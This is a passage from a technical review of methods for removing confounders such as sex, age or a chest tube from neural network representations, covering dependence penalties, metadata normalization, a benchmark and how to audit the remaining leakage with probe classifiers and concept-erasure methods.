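D = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √(dCov(z₁, z₁) · dCov(z₂, z₂))

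The result lies between 0 and 1, and for the full population it is 0 only if the two parts are independent.

**Mutual information** measures how much one part reveals about the other. An estimator called MINE trains an extra network T to give high scores to real pairs, where z₁ and z₂ come from the same patient, and low scores to shuffled pairs:

D = max over T of {average of T on real pairs − ln(average of e^T on shuffled pairs)}

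This is a lower bound on the mutual information, so a poorly trained T underestimates the dependence, as a weak adversary does. Müller and Berens update T on several batches for every update of the encoder.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares two sets of points. It adds the average similarities within the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, so it is close to zero when both sets have the same distribution. Makar and colleagues use it to compare the representations of the two confounder groups, such as women and men, in reweighted data. Müller and Berens instead compare z₁ with z₂, which doesn't measure dependence. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, their distributions would be identical, so the penalty would be about zero even though each part would completely determine the other.

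A dependence penalty can conflict with accuracy for the same reason that requiring marginal independence can. If z₁ contained the exact diagnosis and z₂ the exact sex, their distance correlation in the 80/20 population would be 0.6, and the encoder could lower it only by making one of the parts less accurate. Rebalancing the population makes the distance correlation zero and removes the conflict. Makar and colleagues similarly argue for combining reweighting with their penalty, since the penalty alone gives a biased model and reweighting alone gives an imprecise one.

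*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) proposes another solution, penalizing only the dependence that remains among cases with the same value of an attribute. If z₁ encodes the diagnosis exactly, it is constant among cases with the same diagnosis and can't depend on z₂, so the penalty is zero. But this method again needs an adversary, to tell real combinations of z₁ and z₂ from shuffled ones.

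### Subtracting the confounder from the features

Metadata Normalization applies ordinary regression inside the network. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, add a layer that treats each feature f as a part explained by the confounders X plus a remainder r, and passes on only r:

f = Xβ + r, with β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf

If the confounder is related to the target, the regression has to include the target y as well:

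f = Xβ_X + yβ_y + r

The layer then subtracts only Xβ_X. For example, suppose a feature increases by 2 if a patient has the disease and by 1 if the patient is a woman.

| Group | Original feature | After regression on sex alone | After regression on sex and disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with the disease | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Healthy women | 1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Men with the disease | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy men | 0 | 0 | 0 |

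In the 80/20 population, the average is 2.6 for women and 0.4 for men. Regression on sex alone estimates the effect of sex as 2.2, although 1.2 of that comes from the disease. Including the disease in the regression gives the correct effect of 1.

The trained network needs the confounder's value, but not the diagnosis, for every new patient, because the layer uses that value to calculate how much to subtract. The other methods in this section need the confounder only during training.

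Small batches make the estimate of β unreliable. Lu and colleagues showed this with 2,000 artificial images on which no classifier could exceed 83.3% accuracy without using the confounder. An ordinary network reached 94.1%. With normalization after several layers, accuracy was 89.5% for batches of 200 images and 83.4% when every batch contained the whole dataset.

Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, solve this by keeping a running estimate. For a new case with confounder and target values x and feature value f, they update

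β ← β + K(f − xᵀβ)

The bracketed term is the error of the current estimate. The gain K determines how much to correct it, and shrinks as evidence accumulates. On similar artificial images with batches of only two, the recursive version came within 0.3 points of the 83.3% limit, while the original version missed it by 8.1 points. With batches of 256, the original version came closer. The recursive version also suits transformers and data that arrive over several years.

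Shah and colleagues compared recursive normalization with an adversary on brain scans of 10,686 children. The task was to identify a child's sex, and the confounder was a puberty score. Accuracy was 86.9% for an ordinary network, 85.1% with recursive normalization and 81.6% with the adversary. The squared distance correlation between the network's features for girls and their puberty scores fell from 0.022 to 0.009 with normalization and to 0.015 with the adversary.

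In a test on skin images, a network with a single recursive layer just before the output was 69% accurate, compared with 71% for the ordinary network. Adding layers throughout the transformer lowered accuracy to between 53% and 55%, and none of these versions removed more of the confounder than the single layer did.

### The benchmark

Müller and Berens compared rebalancing by oversampling, gradient reversal and the three dependence penalties on three datasets:

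- handwritten digits, with a target of below five or not and the thickness of the strokes as the confounder
- chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) as the target and sex as the confounder
- retinal scans, with deposits called drusen as the target and an artificial image filter as the confounder

In each training set, 95% of the cases followed one pattern, which for the X-rays was women without effusion and men with it. The original test set kept the dataset's own mix of cases. The balanced test set had no association between target and confounder. In the inverted test set, 95% of the cases were of the kinds that were rare in training.

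The table shows the X-ray results. Leakage is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier that predicts a patient's sex from the 30 patients with the most similar target features. Müller and Berens measured it on the balanced test set, where random guessing gives 50%.

| Method | AUROC, original | AUROC, inverted | Leakage of sex | Minutes to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 | 46 | 85% | 6 |
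| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversary | 83 | 64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 85 | 72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 86 | 84 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 74 | 49 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 82 | 77 | 60% | 1 |

Each method's AUROC was the same on the balanced and original test sets. The inverted scores varied by 3 to 9 points between training runs, so the differences between 84 and 85 are not meaningful.

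Distance correlation did almost nothing on its own but worked very well with rebalancing, as expected from the conflict between the penalty and accuracy. Mutual information worked without rebalancing, apparently because it gave up some accuracy on cases that fit the training pattern. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) also tested on such cases in an earlier version of the X-ray experiment, which used a larger network and is reported in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*. Mutual information lowered AUROC on these cases from 98.5 to 93.8, while distance correlation lowered it only to 98.3. On inverted data, the methods ranked in much the same order as in the later benchmark.

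The adversary's poor result applies to only one version of the method. Müller and Berens trained it on all patients, so it also penalized signs of effusion, because those signs helped to predict sex. They didn't test an adversary restricted to patients with the same diagnosis, like the one in CF-Net.

#### Similar AUROC, different representations

Rebalancing alone and rebalancing with distance correlation had nearly the same AUROC under inversion, but sex was much easier to predict from the representation learned with rebalancing alone (67% against 54%). AUROC depends only on the head's output, and the head can ignore information in the representation. Suppose z₁ has two numbers, one for signs of effusion and one for sex, and the head gives the second a weight of zero. The second number then has no effect on the head's predictions, but a nearest-neighbor classifier could still use it to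 predict the patient's sex.

This leftover information may do no harm if nobody changes the head. But retraining the head can bring the shortcut back, as with weight filtering. The leftover information also matters if a hospital shares the representation or uses it for other tasks.

The difference was even larger on the other datasets:

| Method | Digits: inverted AUROC | Digits: leakage | Retina: inverted AUROC | Retina: leakage |
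|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 80% | 74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84% | 90 | 80% |
| Adversary | 96 | 59% | 93 | 76% |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 96 | 55% | 92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 64% | 88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 52% | 98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 98 | 48% | 97 | 53% |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 97 | 52% | 97 | 54% |
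| MMD | 91 | 72% | 82 | 88% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 | 98% | 93 | 96% |

Rebalancing raised the AUROC for digits from 88 to 97 even though stroke thickness became slightly easier to predict. The adversary did about as well as rebalancing on both datasets and leaked less, so it isn't always as weak as it was on the X-rays. MMD with rebalancing leaked more than ordinary training. Müller and Berens suggest that this is because MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that the formula doesn't penalize a z₁ that contains the same information as z₂.

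#### Stronger correlations and computing costs

Müller and Berens also varied the share of training cases that followed the pattern and tested each network on inverted data. For digits, no method helped much up to 85%. At 95%, most methods raised AUROC by about 5 to 10 points over ordinary training, and at 98% the best ones raised it by 25 to 30. For retinal scans, improvements began at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. For X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, but the adversary got worse above 90% unless the data were also rebalanced.

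Mutual information was by far the slowest method, taking 501 minutes on digits, compared with one minute for ordinary training and three for distance correlation with rebalancing. Distance correlation with rebalancing is usually the better choice because its results were just as good.

The benchmark used a representation of only four numbers, two for each part, and with some methods the target part collapsed onto a line. A larger representation would have more dimensions in which to encode the confounder. Each dataset had one binary confounder, and the image networks for the two medical tasks started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Müller and Berens didn't test Metadata Normalization or weight filtering. The original filter wouldn't have changed the 85% leakage, because it doesn't alter the encoder, but its AUROC on inverted data is unknown.

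### Which method to use

Rebalancing is the best starting point for a single binary confounder with a reasonable number of counterexamples, because it is quick and has almost nothing to tune. A distance correlation penalty is worth adding if other people will reuse the representation or retrain the head.

When there are few counterexamples, rebalancing with a penalty is still the most promising option, but the benchmark provides little evidence about very small groups. Müller and colleagues had 546 X-rays for each rare combination. With only a dozen, oversampling would repeat the same few patients, and the network could memorize them. To choose the strength of the penalty, Makar and colleagues first reject every model whose confounder groups still differ significantly on validation data, then take the most accurate of the rest. But if the validation set is small, the significance test may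 miss real differences.

**No counterexamples.** If every patient with the disease is a woman and every healthy person is a man, all of these methods fail because of the lack of overlap that Zhao and colleagues warned about. There are no healthy women to repeat or reweight, and regression on both variables has no unique solution. An adversary trained on everyone would remove the signs of disease along with sex, and one trained only on healthy people would have no women to learn from. The user needs more data, such as scans of healthy people of both sexes, preferably from the same scanners.

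Rebalancing becomes impractical with many confounders, as Pfeuffer and colleagues point out. Five yes-or-no confounders and a yes-or-no target have 64 combinations, so 1,000 patients would give about 16 per combination on average, and some would have none. Rebalancing can still work with two confounders. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) predicted effusion from X-rays with sex and age as confounders. On inverted data, accuracy was 43% for ordinary training and 70% for both rebalancing and a mutual-information penalty that covered the two confounders at once. In their brain-scan experiment, rebalancing enlarged the training set by 224%, while the penalty needed no extra cases.

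Several adversaries at once can be hard to train. In *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,262 brain scans into four diagnostic groups, with hospital site, sex and age as confounders. Adversarial training had an average accuracy of 26% to 28%, barely better than guessing, and didn't consistently reduce the correlation with age. A version of Metadata Normalization that learns β by gradient descent reached about 51%, slightly above the ordinary network, and more than halved the correlation with age. The test was difficult because two of the three sites had no patients in some of the diagnostic groups. Leming and Im got better results with several adversaries, but on a far larger dataset. For a small dataset with many recorded confounders, normalization is the safer choice if the confounders will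 also be available for new patients.

Rebalancing by a continuous confounder such as age requires dividing patients into groups, and the association can persist within each group. Metadata Normalization can use exact ages, with an extra column for age squared if the relationship is curved. If age will be missing for new patients, an adversary with the squared-correlation loss is a better choice, since it worked well in CF-Net when age was the only confounder. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) cautions that removing all age information is often undesirable, because some of it is clinically useful.

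If the encoder can't be retrained, the simplest option is to refit the head on rebalanced data, which doesn't require the confounder for new patients. The user can also regress the confounder out of the finished features, as *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) does for chest X-rays. Pfeuffer and colleagues note that this requires the confounder for every new patient and leaves omitted-variable bias in place. If the confounder labels come from a different dataset, rebalancing is impossible, but the original confounder filter can still be used.

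## Testing how much of the confounder is left

After removal, the representation may still contain the confounder, or the predictions may still depend on it. The usual way to test the representation is to train an attacker to predict the confounder from it, as in the chest X-ray benchmark. This test is useful even after adversarial training, because an experiment on tweets showed that an attacker can succeed even when the confounder predictor used in training ends up failing.

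### A failed adversary and a successful attacker

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment (positive or negative) or whether it mentioned another user. They used gradient reversal to remove information about the tweet author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and choice of words. In the main experiments, the attributes were unrelated to the targets and so were not confounders, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

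After 50 rounds of training on the sentiment task, the adversary identified the tweet author's race 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same design on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets, guessing would score between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time, so the attacker's 56.0% is not noise. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

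The table gives the results for all four combinations. The "direct" column shows what a network achieved when it trained on the attribute itself.

| Target | Attribute | Direct | Attacker, untreated encoder | Attacker, after adversarial training | Target accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
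| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information in every case, but very little of it for gender and age.

Strengthening the adversary reduced leakage in some cases but not others. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to between 500 and 8,000 didn't reduce leakage of race on the sentiment task, but the best sizes lowered leakage of gender to 55.4% and of age to 54.3%. Raising λ, the weight of the adversary's loss, gave similarly mixed results, and at λ = 5 the network could no longer learn sentiment. Using five adversaries at once reduced leakage of race to 54.8%, but with ten the network failed to learn the main task. Combining these changes brought no further improvement.

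Elazar and Goldberg also made the sentiment data lopsided, with 80% of one class and 20% of the other coming from the same racial group. Leakage was then 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Making the adversary larger increased leakage, to as much as 69.4%.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, found that attackers for the mention task did poorly on new tweets from the same source and on text from other sources. The attackers had learned patterns specific to one sample, which limits what these figures mean. One possible reason is that the gender and age labels came from only 436 Twitter users, with hundreds of tweets each, so an attacker could have scored above chance by recognizing individual authors. An audit can therefore overstate leakage as well as miss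 it, and the attacker should be tested on text from people who are not in its training data.

### Why a failing adversary proves little

During training, the adversary has to adapt to an encoder that keeps changing, whereas an attacker works on a fixed representation and can train until it stops improving. Overfitting is less likely to explain the gap. When Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested attackers only on tweets that the encoder had trained on, accuracy was still 58% to 64%, so the encoder had not fully removed the confounder even from its own training data.

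The information may also be in a form that the adversary can't use. Suppose a feature h is 0 for every man, −2 for half of the women and +2 for the other half. A logistic adversary predicts sex from a weight times h plus a constant. Its best weight is zero, because any other weight raises the loss on one half of the women more than it lowers it on the other half. The adversary then gives everyone a 50% probability, with a loss of 0.69, and sends the encoder no gradient. But an attacker that squares h can identify every person's sex.

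Even a flexible attacker can miss information that is still there, because the attacker is hard to train. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried to remove gender from the representations of short biographies. In one trial, neural-network attackers predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine (a classifier that compares each case with stored examples) was right about 80% of the time. After they compressed the features into fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

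### The audit step by step

1. Freeze the encoder and run it on people whose data neither the encoder nor the removal method has used. Divide them, person by person, into training, validation and test sets for the attackers.
2. Balance these sets so that the target and the confounder are unrelated, or score the attackers separately for each target value.
3. Train attackers of several kinds, such as a linear classifier, a neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbor classifier. Tune each one, repeat the training from several random starts, and choose the best on the validation set.
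4. Compare the winner's test score with chance and with the score of the same attackers on an untreated encoder.
5. Test the predictions themselves on populations with different associations between target and confounder, including the reverse of the training association.

Step 2 matters because an attacker can use the target to predict the confounder, as with the diagnosis in the 80/20 population. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this by balancing the attacker's data, even when the encoder had trained on unbalanced data.

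The attacker should also receive the target as an input. Suppose a feature is +1 for diseased women and healthy men and −1 for everyone else. In a balanced sample, an attacker given only this feature can predict sex no better than chance, but an attacker also given the diagnosis can predict it perfectly.

#### A chest tube that passed two audits

He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* how much an audit can miss when it ignores the target. They used 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They applied LEACE, which adjusts finished features so that their average is the same with and without the attribute.

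A linear attacker trained and tested on the images used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The formula guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence about new images. On new images, the best attacker without access to the diagnosis reached 0.804. When He and colleagues gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only patients with the same diagnosis, it could still identify who had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before LEACE. The features therefore still reveal something about the tube beyond the diagnosis. An auditor who saw only the 0.804 might miss this, because a perfect diagnosis by itself would give 0.886.

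The 80/20 population shows why equal averages can leave this kind of leakage. Suppose a score averages 1 for diseased people and 0 for healthy people of either sex. It then averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Making those averages equal while keeping a gap of 1 between diseased and healthy people of each sex means lowering all the women's scores by 0.6 relative to the men's. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then guess sex from the score.

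Regressing the attribute out of the finished features was worse. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised a neural-network attacker's AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the untreated features. This is a serious concern because the method is one of the few options when the encoder can't be retrained. Including the target in the regression, as Metadata Normalization does, should prevent the overcorrection.

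#### How much leakage a test can detect

The audit is less reliable when groups are small. Each of He and colleagues' test sets had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. They estimated the noise with a permutation test, which measures how well an attacker scores by chance when the labels are shuffled, and counted an AUROC as evidence of leakage only if it was clearly above 0.578.

A similar calculation shows how many people an audit needs. If an attacker guesses on n balanced test cases, the standard error of its accuracy is about 0.5/√n. With 100 people, that is five percentage points, so the 56% accuracy that Elazar and Goldberg found would be hard to distinguish from chance. With about 280 people, 56% would be two standard errors above chance.

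### What nonlinear erasure can achieve

LEACE guarantees protection only against linear attackers, and only on the data used to fit it. Using celebrity photographs, He and colleagues also tested it with 85 pairs of attributes and four encoders. On new photographs, linear attackers had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, while neural network attackers reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Two methods from 2026 try to stop nonlinear attackers as well. Both use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which resembles the distance correlation penalty but starts from similarities instead of distances. For n cases, let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity between the representations of cases i and j, and Lᵢⱼ the similarity between their confounder values. After centering both tables as that penalty does,

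HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC over the whole population is zero only if the representation and the confounder are independent, in which case no attacker could predict the confounder better than chance. But a program can only estimate HSIC from a sample, and training may not bring it to zero.

#### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, modifies the features a language model has already produced, without changing the model itself. It trains a small encoder to lower the HSIC between the encoder's output and the unwanted attribute, while keeping HSIC high with the original features and, if labels are available, with the target. It then selects functions of the encoder's output that are related to the information worth keeping but unrelated to the attribute, and repeats both steps.

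Akbari and colleagues tried to recover the erased attribute from each representation with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator reduced this accuracy to about chance on all three main datasets, while the best earlier methods left it 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on features from a fine-tuned BERT model. These results are experimental, and the researchers say that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

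How much accuracy is lost on the target task depends heavily on how the attribute is correlated with the target. The table shows sentiment accuracy on tweets as Obliviator removes race. The columns give the racial mix within each sentiment class.

| Best attacker's accuracy on race | 50/50 | 60/40 | 70/30 | 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
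| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Reducing leakage to 55% lowered accuracy by less than one point with balanced data and by almost 15 points in the 80/20 case. Akbari and colleagues attribute the difference to biased estimates of HSIC from unbalanced samples. The conflict between marginal independence and accuracy probably contributes too, because sentiment itself helps predict race in those samples.

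#### A conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder turns the original features x into a representation z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from z and the confounder c. Training minimizes

average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

where d is the decoder. Since the decoder receives c separately, z doesn't need to contain it, and the reconstruction error encourages z to keep everything else.

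Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is exactly independent of c, then z keeps as much information about x as any representation independent of c can. The proof assumes that the other content in x is independent of c. Confounded data violate this assumption, because the other content includes signs of disease, which are more common in one sex. When the researchers gradually broke the assumption in a simulation, attackers still predicted c no better than chance, but the representation lost more and more of the content associated with c. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the ideal solution it describes.

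The autoencoder gave better results than Obliviator on the biographies, where the target was the person's profession and 53.7% of the people were men. On the untreated BERT features, an attacker identified gender more than 99% of the time, and another classifier identified the profession 80.5% of the time. When the autoencoder lowered gender accuracy to about 56%, profession accuracy was still about 74%. In the same comparison, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 61% when it used profession labels and 56% when it didn't. With features from the larger DeepSeek model, the autoencoder lowered profession accuracy from 84.8% to 76.3%, at a gender accuracy of about 57%. These figures somewhat overstate typical performance, because Simai and colleagues trained each method from five random starts and reported the run with the best trade-off.

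Other attackers recovered slightly more of the confounder in one of the tweet datasets. A neural network predicted race on the mention task with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbor classifier with 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing.

Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly, by comparing HSIC on new data with its value after shuffling the race labels. They ran the test on 20 separate samples of each size. On the mention task, it detected dependence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of the samples of 2,000 and 13 of the samples of 5,000. It detected dependence in all samples from untreated BERT. The method had removed most of the dependence, but an attacker with enough data could still find some.

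If a user can calculate the original features from the transformed ones, the transformation hasn't removed any information, even if attackers score lower. Simai and colleagues tested MiMiC, a linear transformation meant to steer a language model away from toxic text. Attackers identified toxic prompts 86.8% of the time from the original features and 71.3% of the time from the transformed ones. When the researchers undid the transformation with its inverse formula, the rate rose to 84.9%.

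### Information that is present and information that is used

An attacker can find the confounder in the representation even when the head doesn't use it, as happened with rebalancing in the benchmark. The original confounder filter can change the predictions a great deal but never changes the score of an attacker on the representation, so we can't use that score to judge whether the filter worked.

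Step 5 of the audit tests whether the head uses the confounder. If accuracy falls as the association between target and confounder weakens and then reverses, the head is probably relying on the confounder. Errors can cancel out in the accuracy figure, so the test should also compare predictions between groups with the same target value.

The head's output can provide further evidence. Before LEACE, the scores from He and colleagues' linear classifier for collapsed lungs separated images with and without a tube at an AUROC of 0.909. A perfect diagnosis would reach only 0.886, so the scores contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. The classifier also distinguished patients with collapsed lungs from healthy patients without a tube more easily when the collapsed-lung patients had a tube (0.95) than when they didn't (0.89). After LEACE, a retrained classifier reached 0.61 and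 0.81, so it had trouble recognizing collapsed lungs in patients treated with a tube.

Another approach is to remove the information and see what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with language models and grammatical properties such as a word's part of speech. Properties that were easy to predict from the representation were not necessarily ones that the model used. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides the test into four questions:

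- Does the representation contain the property?
- Does the model do worse after its removal?
- Does it do worse than after the removal of the same amount of random information?
- Does adding the property back restore most of the performance?

The third question is the control that the weight-masking studies covered earlier left out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the whole test also assumes the removal takes out only the chosen property. If removing sex also damages signs of the disease, accuracy will fall even if the head never used sex.

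### Suppressing clinical variables in prostate scans

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading*, applied this idea to a medical task where nobody knew which variables were harmful. Their network predicted from MRI scans whether a prostate cancer was in Grade Group 2 or higher on the scale pathologists use. They then trained a separate version for each of 12 clinical variables, using gradient reversal to make that variable harder to predict from the features.

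The table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, for five variables. The first column of results comes from the hospital that supplied the 2,903 training and test scans, and the second from 576 patients in a separate study, PROMIS. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Suppressed variable | Same hospital (67.6 without suppression) | PROMIS (64.6 without suppression) |
|---|---|---|
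| Age | +1.23* | +0.78 |
| Body-mass index | +0.84* | −0.50 |
| Alcohol use | +1.42* | +0.47* |
| PSA, a blood marker | −1.91* | −1.54* |
| Prostate volume | −7.61* | −3.15* |

The researchers interpret a gain as a sign that the variable was a shortcut and a loss as a sign that it carried useful information about the cancer. If nothing changes, the network may not have used the variable, or other features may have replaced it. The researchers present these interpretations as possibilities to study further, not as proof of a causal role.

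The drops in performance are the more convincing half of the results. PSA and prostate volume are both medically relevant, and suppressing them lowered performance in both groups of patients. But prostate volume affects how the whole scan looks, so suppressing it may also have destroyed other features.

The gains are harder to explain by the removal of shortcuts because, as with the lung scans in the original filter's experiments, removing a shortcut shouldn't raise the score on test patients from the same source as the training data. Suppressing each of the other ten variables, besides PSA and prostate volume, also raised the AUROC on these patients, by an average of 0.74 points. Gradient reversal may have reduced overfitting whichever variable it targeted. Suppressing a randomly shuffled variable would have tested this.

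The study also doesn't report training any fresh attackers, so it is unclear how much of each variable the suppression removed. This uncertainty matters most where the results barely changed. For example, only 467 scans had a recorded rectal examination result, so that adversary had little data to learn from.

### What to report

Each of these tests can detect certain failures and will miss others.

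| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's accuracy during training | The current adversary succeeds or fails | That the information is gone |
| Fresh attackers | The confounder is still predictable, if they beat chance on new people | That a different attacker would fail, or that the head uses the confounder |
| Direct test of independence | Some dependence remains, even if no attacker found it | That there is none, since a larger sample might reveal it |
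| Accuracy under changed associations | The predictions hold up or break down in those populations | That a retrained head would also ignore the confounder |
| Suppressing a variable and retraining | Performance depends on something that suppression changed | That the variable itself was responsible |

A sound report of removal starts with the intended kind of independence, marginal or conditional, and tests that one. It should then include:

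- **The people.** How many were in each combination of target and confounder, and whether anyone appeared in more than one set.
- **The attackers.** Their types, settings and number of restarts, with the best test score and its margin of error for each target value. Attackers that read features of the target instead of the confounder need a separate check, which the next section covers.
- **The comparisons.** The same attackers on an untreated encoder, and a network trained directly on the confounder.
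- **The cost.** Target accuracy at several strengths of removal, averaged over all training runs, because a single point or the best run can hide a steep loss.
- **The predictions.** Accuracy and error rates for each group at several ratios, including the reverse of the training ratio.

The conclusion should be no broader than the tests. For example, a paper could report that four types of attacker, trained on 5,000 new patients, scored within two points of chance when predicting sex, which other researchers can check. It should not conclude that the network no longer contains any information about sex, because no finite set of attackers can prove that.

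## When the confounder predictor relies on the task's own features

Confounder filtering and adversarial training both assume that the confounder predictor shows where the confounder is. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this assumption can fail even when the confounder is easy to predict from its own features. The predictor may use features of the target as well, and the removal method then damages them. (They write "concept" for any unwanted attribute, whether or not it is a confounder in the causal sense.)

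### The lemma

In the 80/20 population, signs of the disease can help a sex predictor, because more women are ill. Kumar and colleagues instead consider a fixed encoder whose features form two separate sets, one for the target and one for the confounder. A linear predictor can identify the confounder perfectly from the confounder's own features, so the target features can't improve its accuracy.

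Many boundaries would separate the two groups perfectly. The proof concerns the predictor with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training case. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on such data if training goes on long enough.

The lemma concerns the cases nearest the boundary of the best predictor that uses only the confounder's features. If the target features alone could separate the two groups among those cases, the maximum-margin predictor gives the target features some weight.

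Four patients are enough to show why. Each has a disease feature t and a sex feature s.

| Patient | t | s | Distance using s only | Distance using 0.6t + 0.8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with the disease | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Healthy woman | −5 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Man with the disease | 5 | −15 | 15 | 9 |
| Healthy man | −3 | −4 | 4 | 5 |

The sex feature alone identifies everyone's sex correctly, with a margin of 4. The hardest cases are the diseased woman and the healthy man, and for both of them the disease feature also helps predict sex correctly. Tilting the predictor slightly, to 0.1t + 0.995s, raises their margins from 4 to 4.28. The margins for the healthy woman and the diseased man drop from 15 to 14.4, which is still well above the minimum. The general proof uses the same reasoning. For a small tilt, the gain on the hardest cases is proportional to the tilt and the loss only to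 its square, so some tilt always raises the margin. Here the best direction is 0.6t + 0.8s, which raises the margin to 5 without changing any predictions.

A confounded dataset can easily meet this condition by chance. With 400 diseased women and only 100 healthy ones, the woman nearest the boundary will probably be diseased. A large representation makes this even easier. With 768 features and a few hundred hardest cases, some combination of target features will usually separate those cases even if target and confounder are unrelated, although that combination may not matter for the diagnosis. Kumar and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary when the confounder has only one feature. If the hardest cases don't line up in this way, the predictor doesn't use the target features.

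### Null-space projection

The clearest damage occurs in null-space projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced for removing attributes such as gender from finished representations. It trains a linear confounder predictor, scales the weights w to length one, and subtracts the part of each representation z that lies in that direction:

z ← z − (w·z)w

That predictor now gives everyone the same score. A new linear predictor can often still recover the confounder from a different direction, so the method trains one and repeats the step.

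If w pointed exactly along the sex feature, one projection would set s to zero and leave t alone. With the tilted predictor, it gives

t′ = 0.64t − 0.48s and s′ = 0.36s − 0.48t

Suppose the diagnostic head was clean and labeled everyone with a positive t as diseased. After the projection, its input depends on sex. For a diseased woman with t = 3 and s = 6, t falls to −0.96 and the head labels her healthy. For a diseased man with t = 3 and s = −6, t rises to 4.8. The diseased woman and the healthy man in the table both end up at (0, 0), so no head could distinguish them. Later projections can't repair this, because each one permanently discards information.

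Repeating the projection makes the damage worse. In two dimensions, a second projection removes the only direction left, so every representation becomes zero. Larger representations take more projections to reach zero, but they shrink whenever a new predictor finds a direction that earlier steps had not removed. On real text, Kumar and colleagues saw the representations shrink without reaching zero, probably because the encoder also held features unrelated to the attribute.

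Two later methods deal with the repetition. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes the direction between the two groups' averages. A single step protected against linear predictors about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection and disturbed the other information less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) follows the gradients of a nonlinear predictor, which avoids the steady shrinking. Neither method guarantees that the direction it removes encodes only the confounder.

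### Why an adversary can miss the difference

Adversarial training needs a separate argument because it doesn't project anything out. Kumar and colleagues put a trainable linear layer on top of a fixed encoder, and a linear head and a linear adversary on top of that layer. The part of the new representation that the head uses can then be treated as a single number, h. The table compares a clean version of h with one that includes some of the sex feature.

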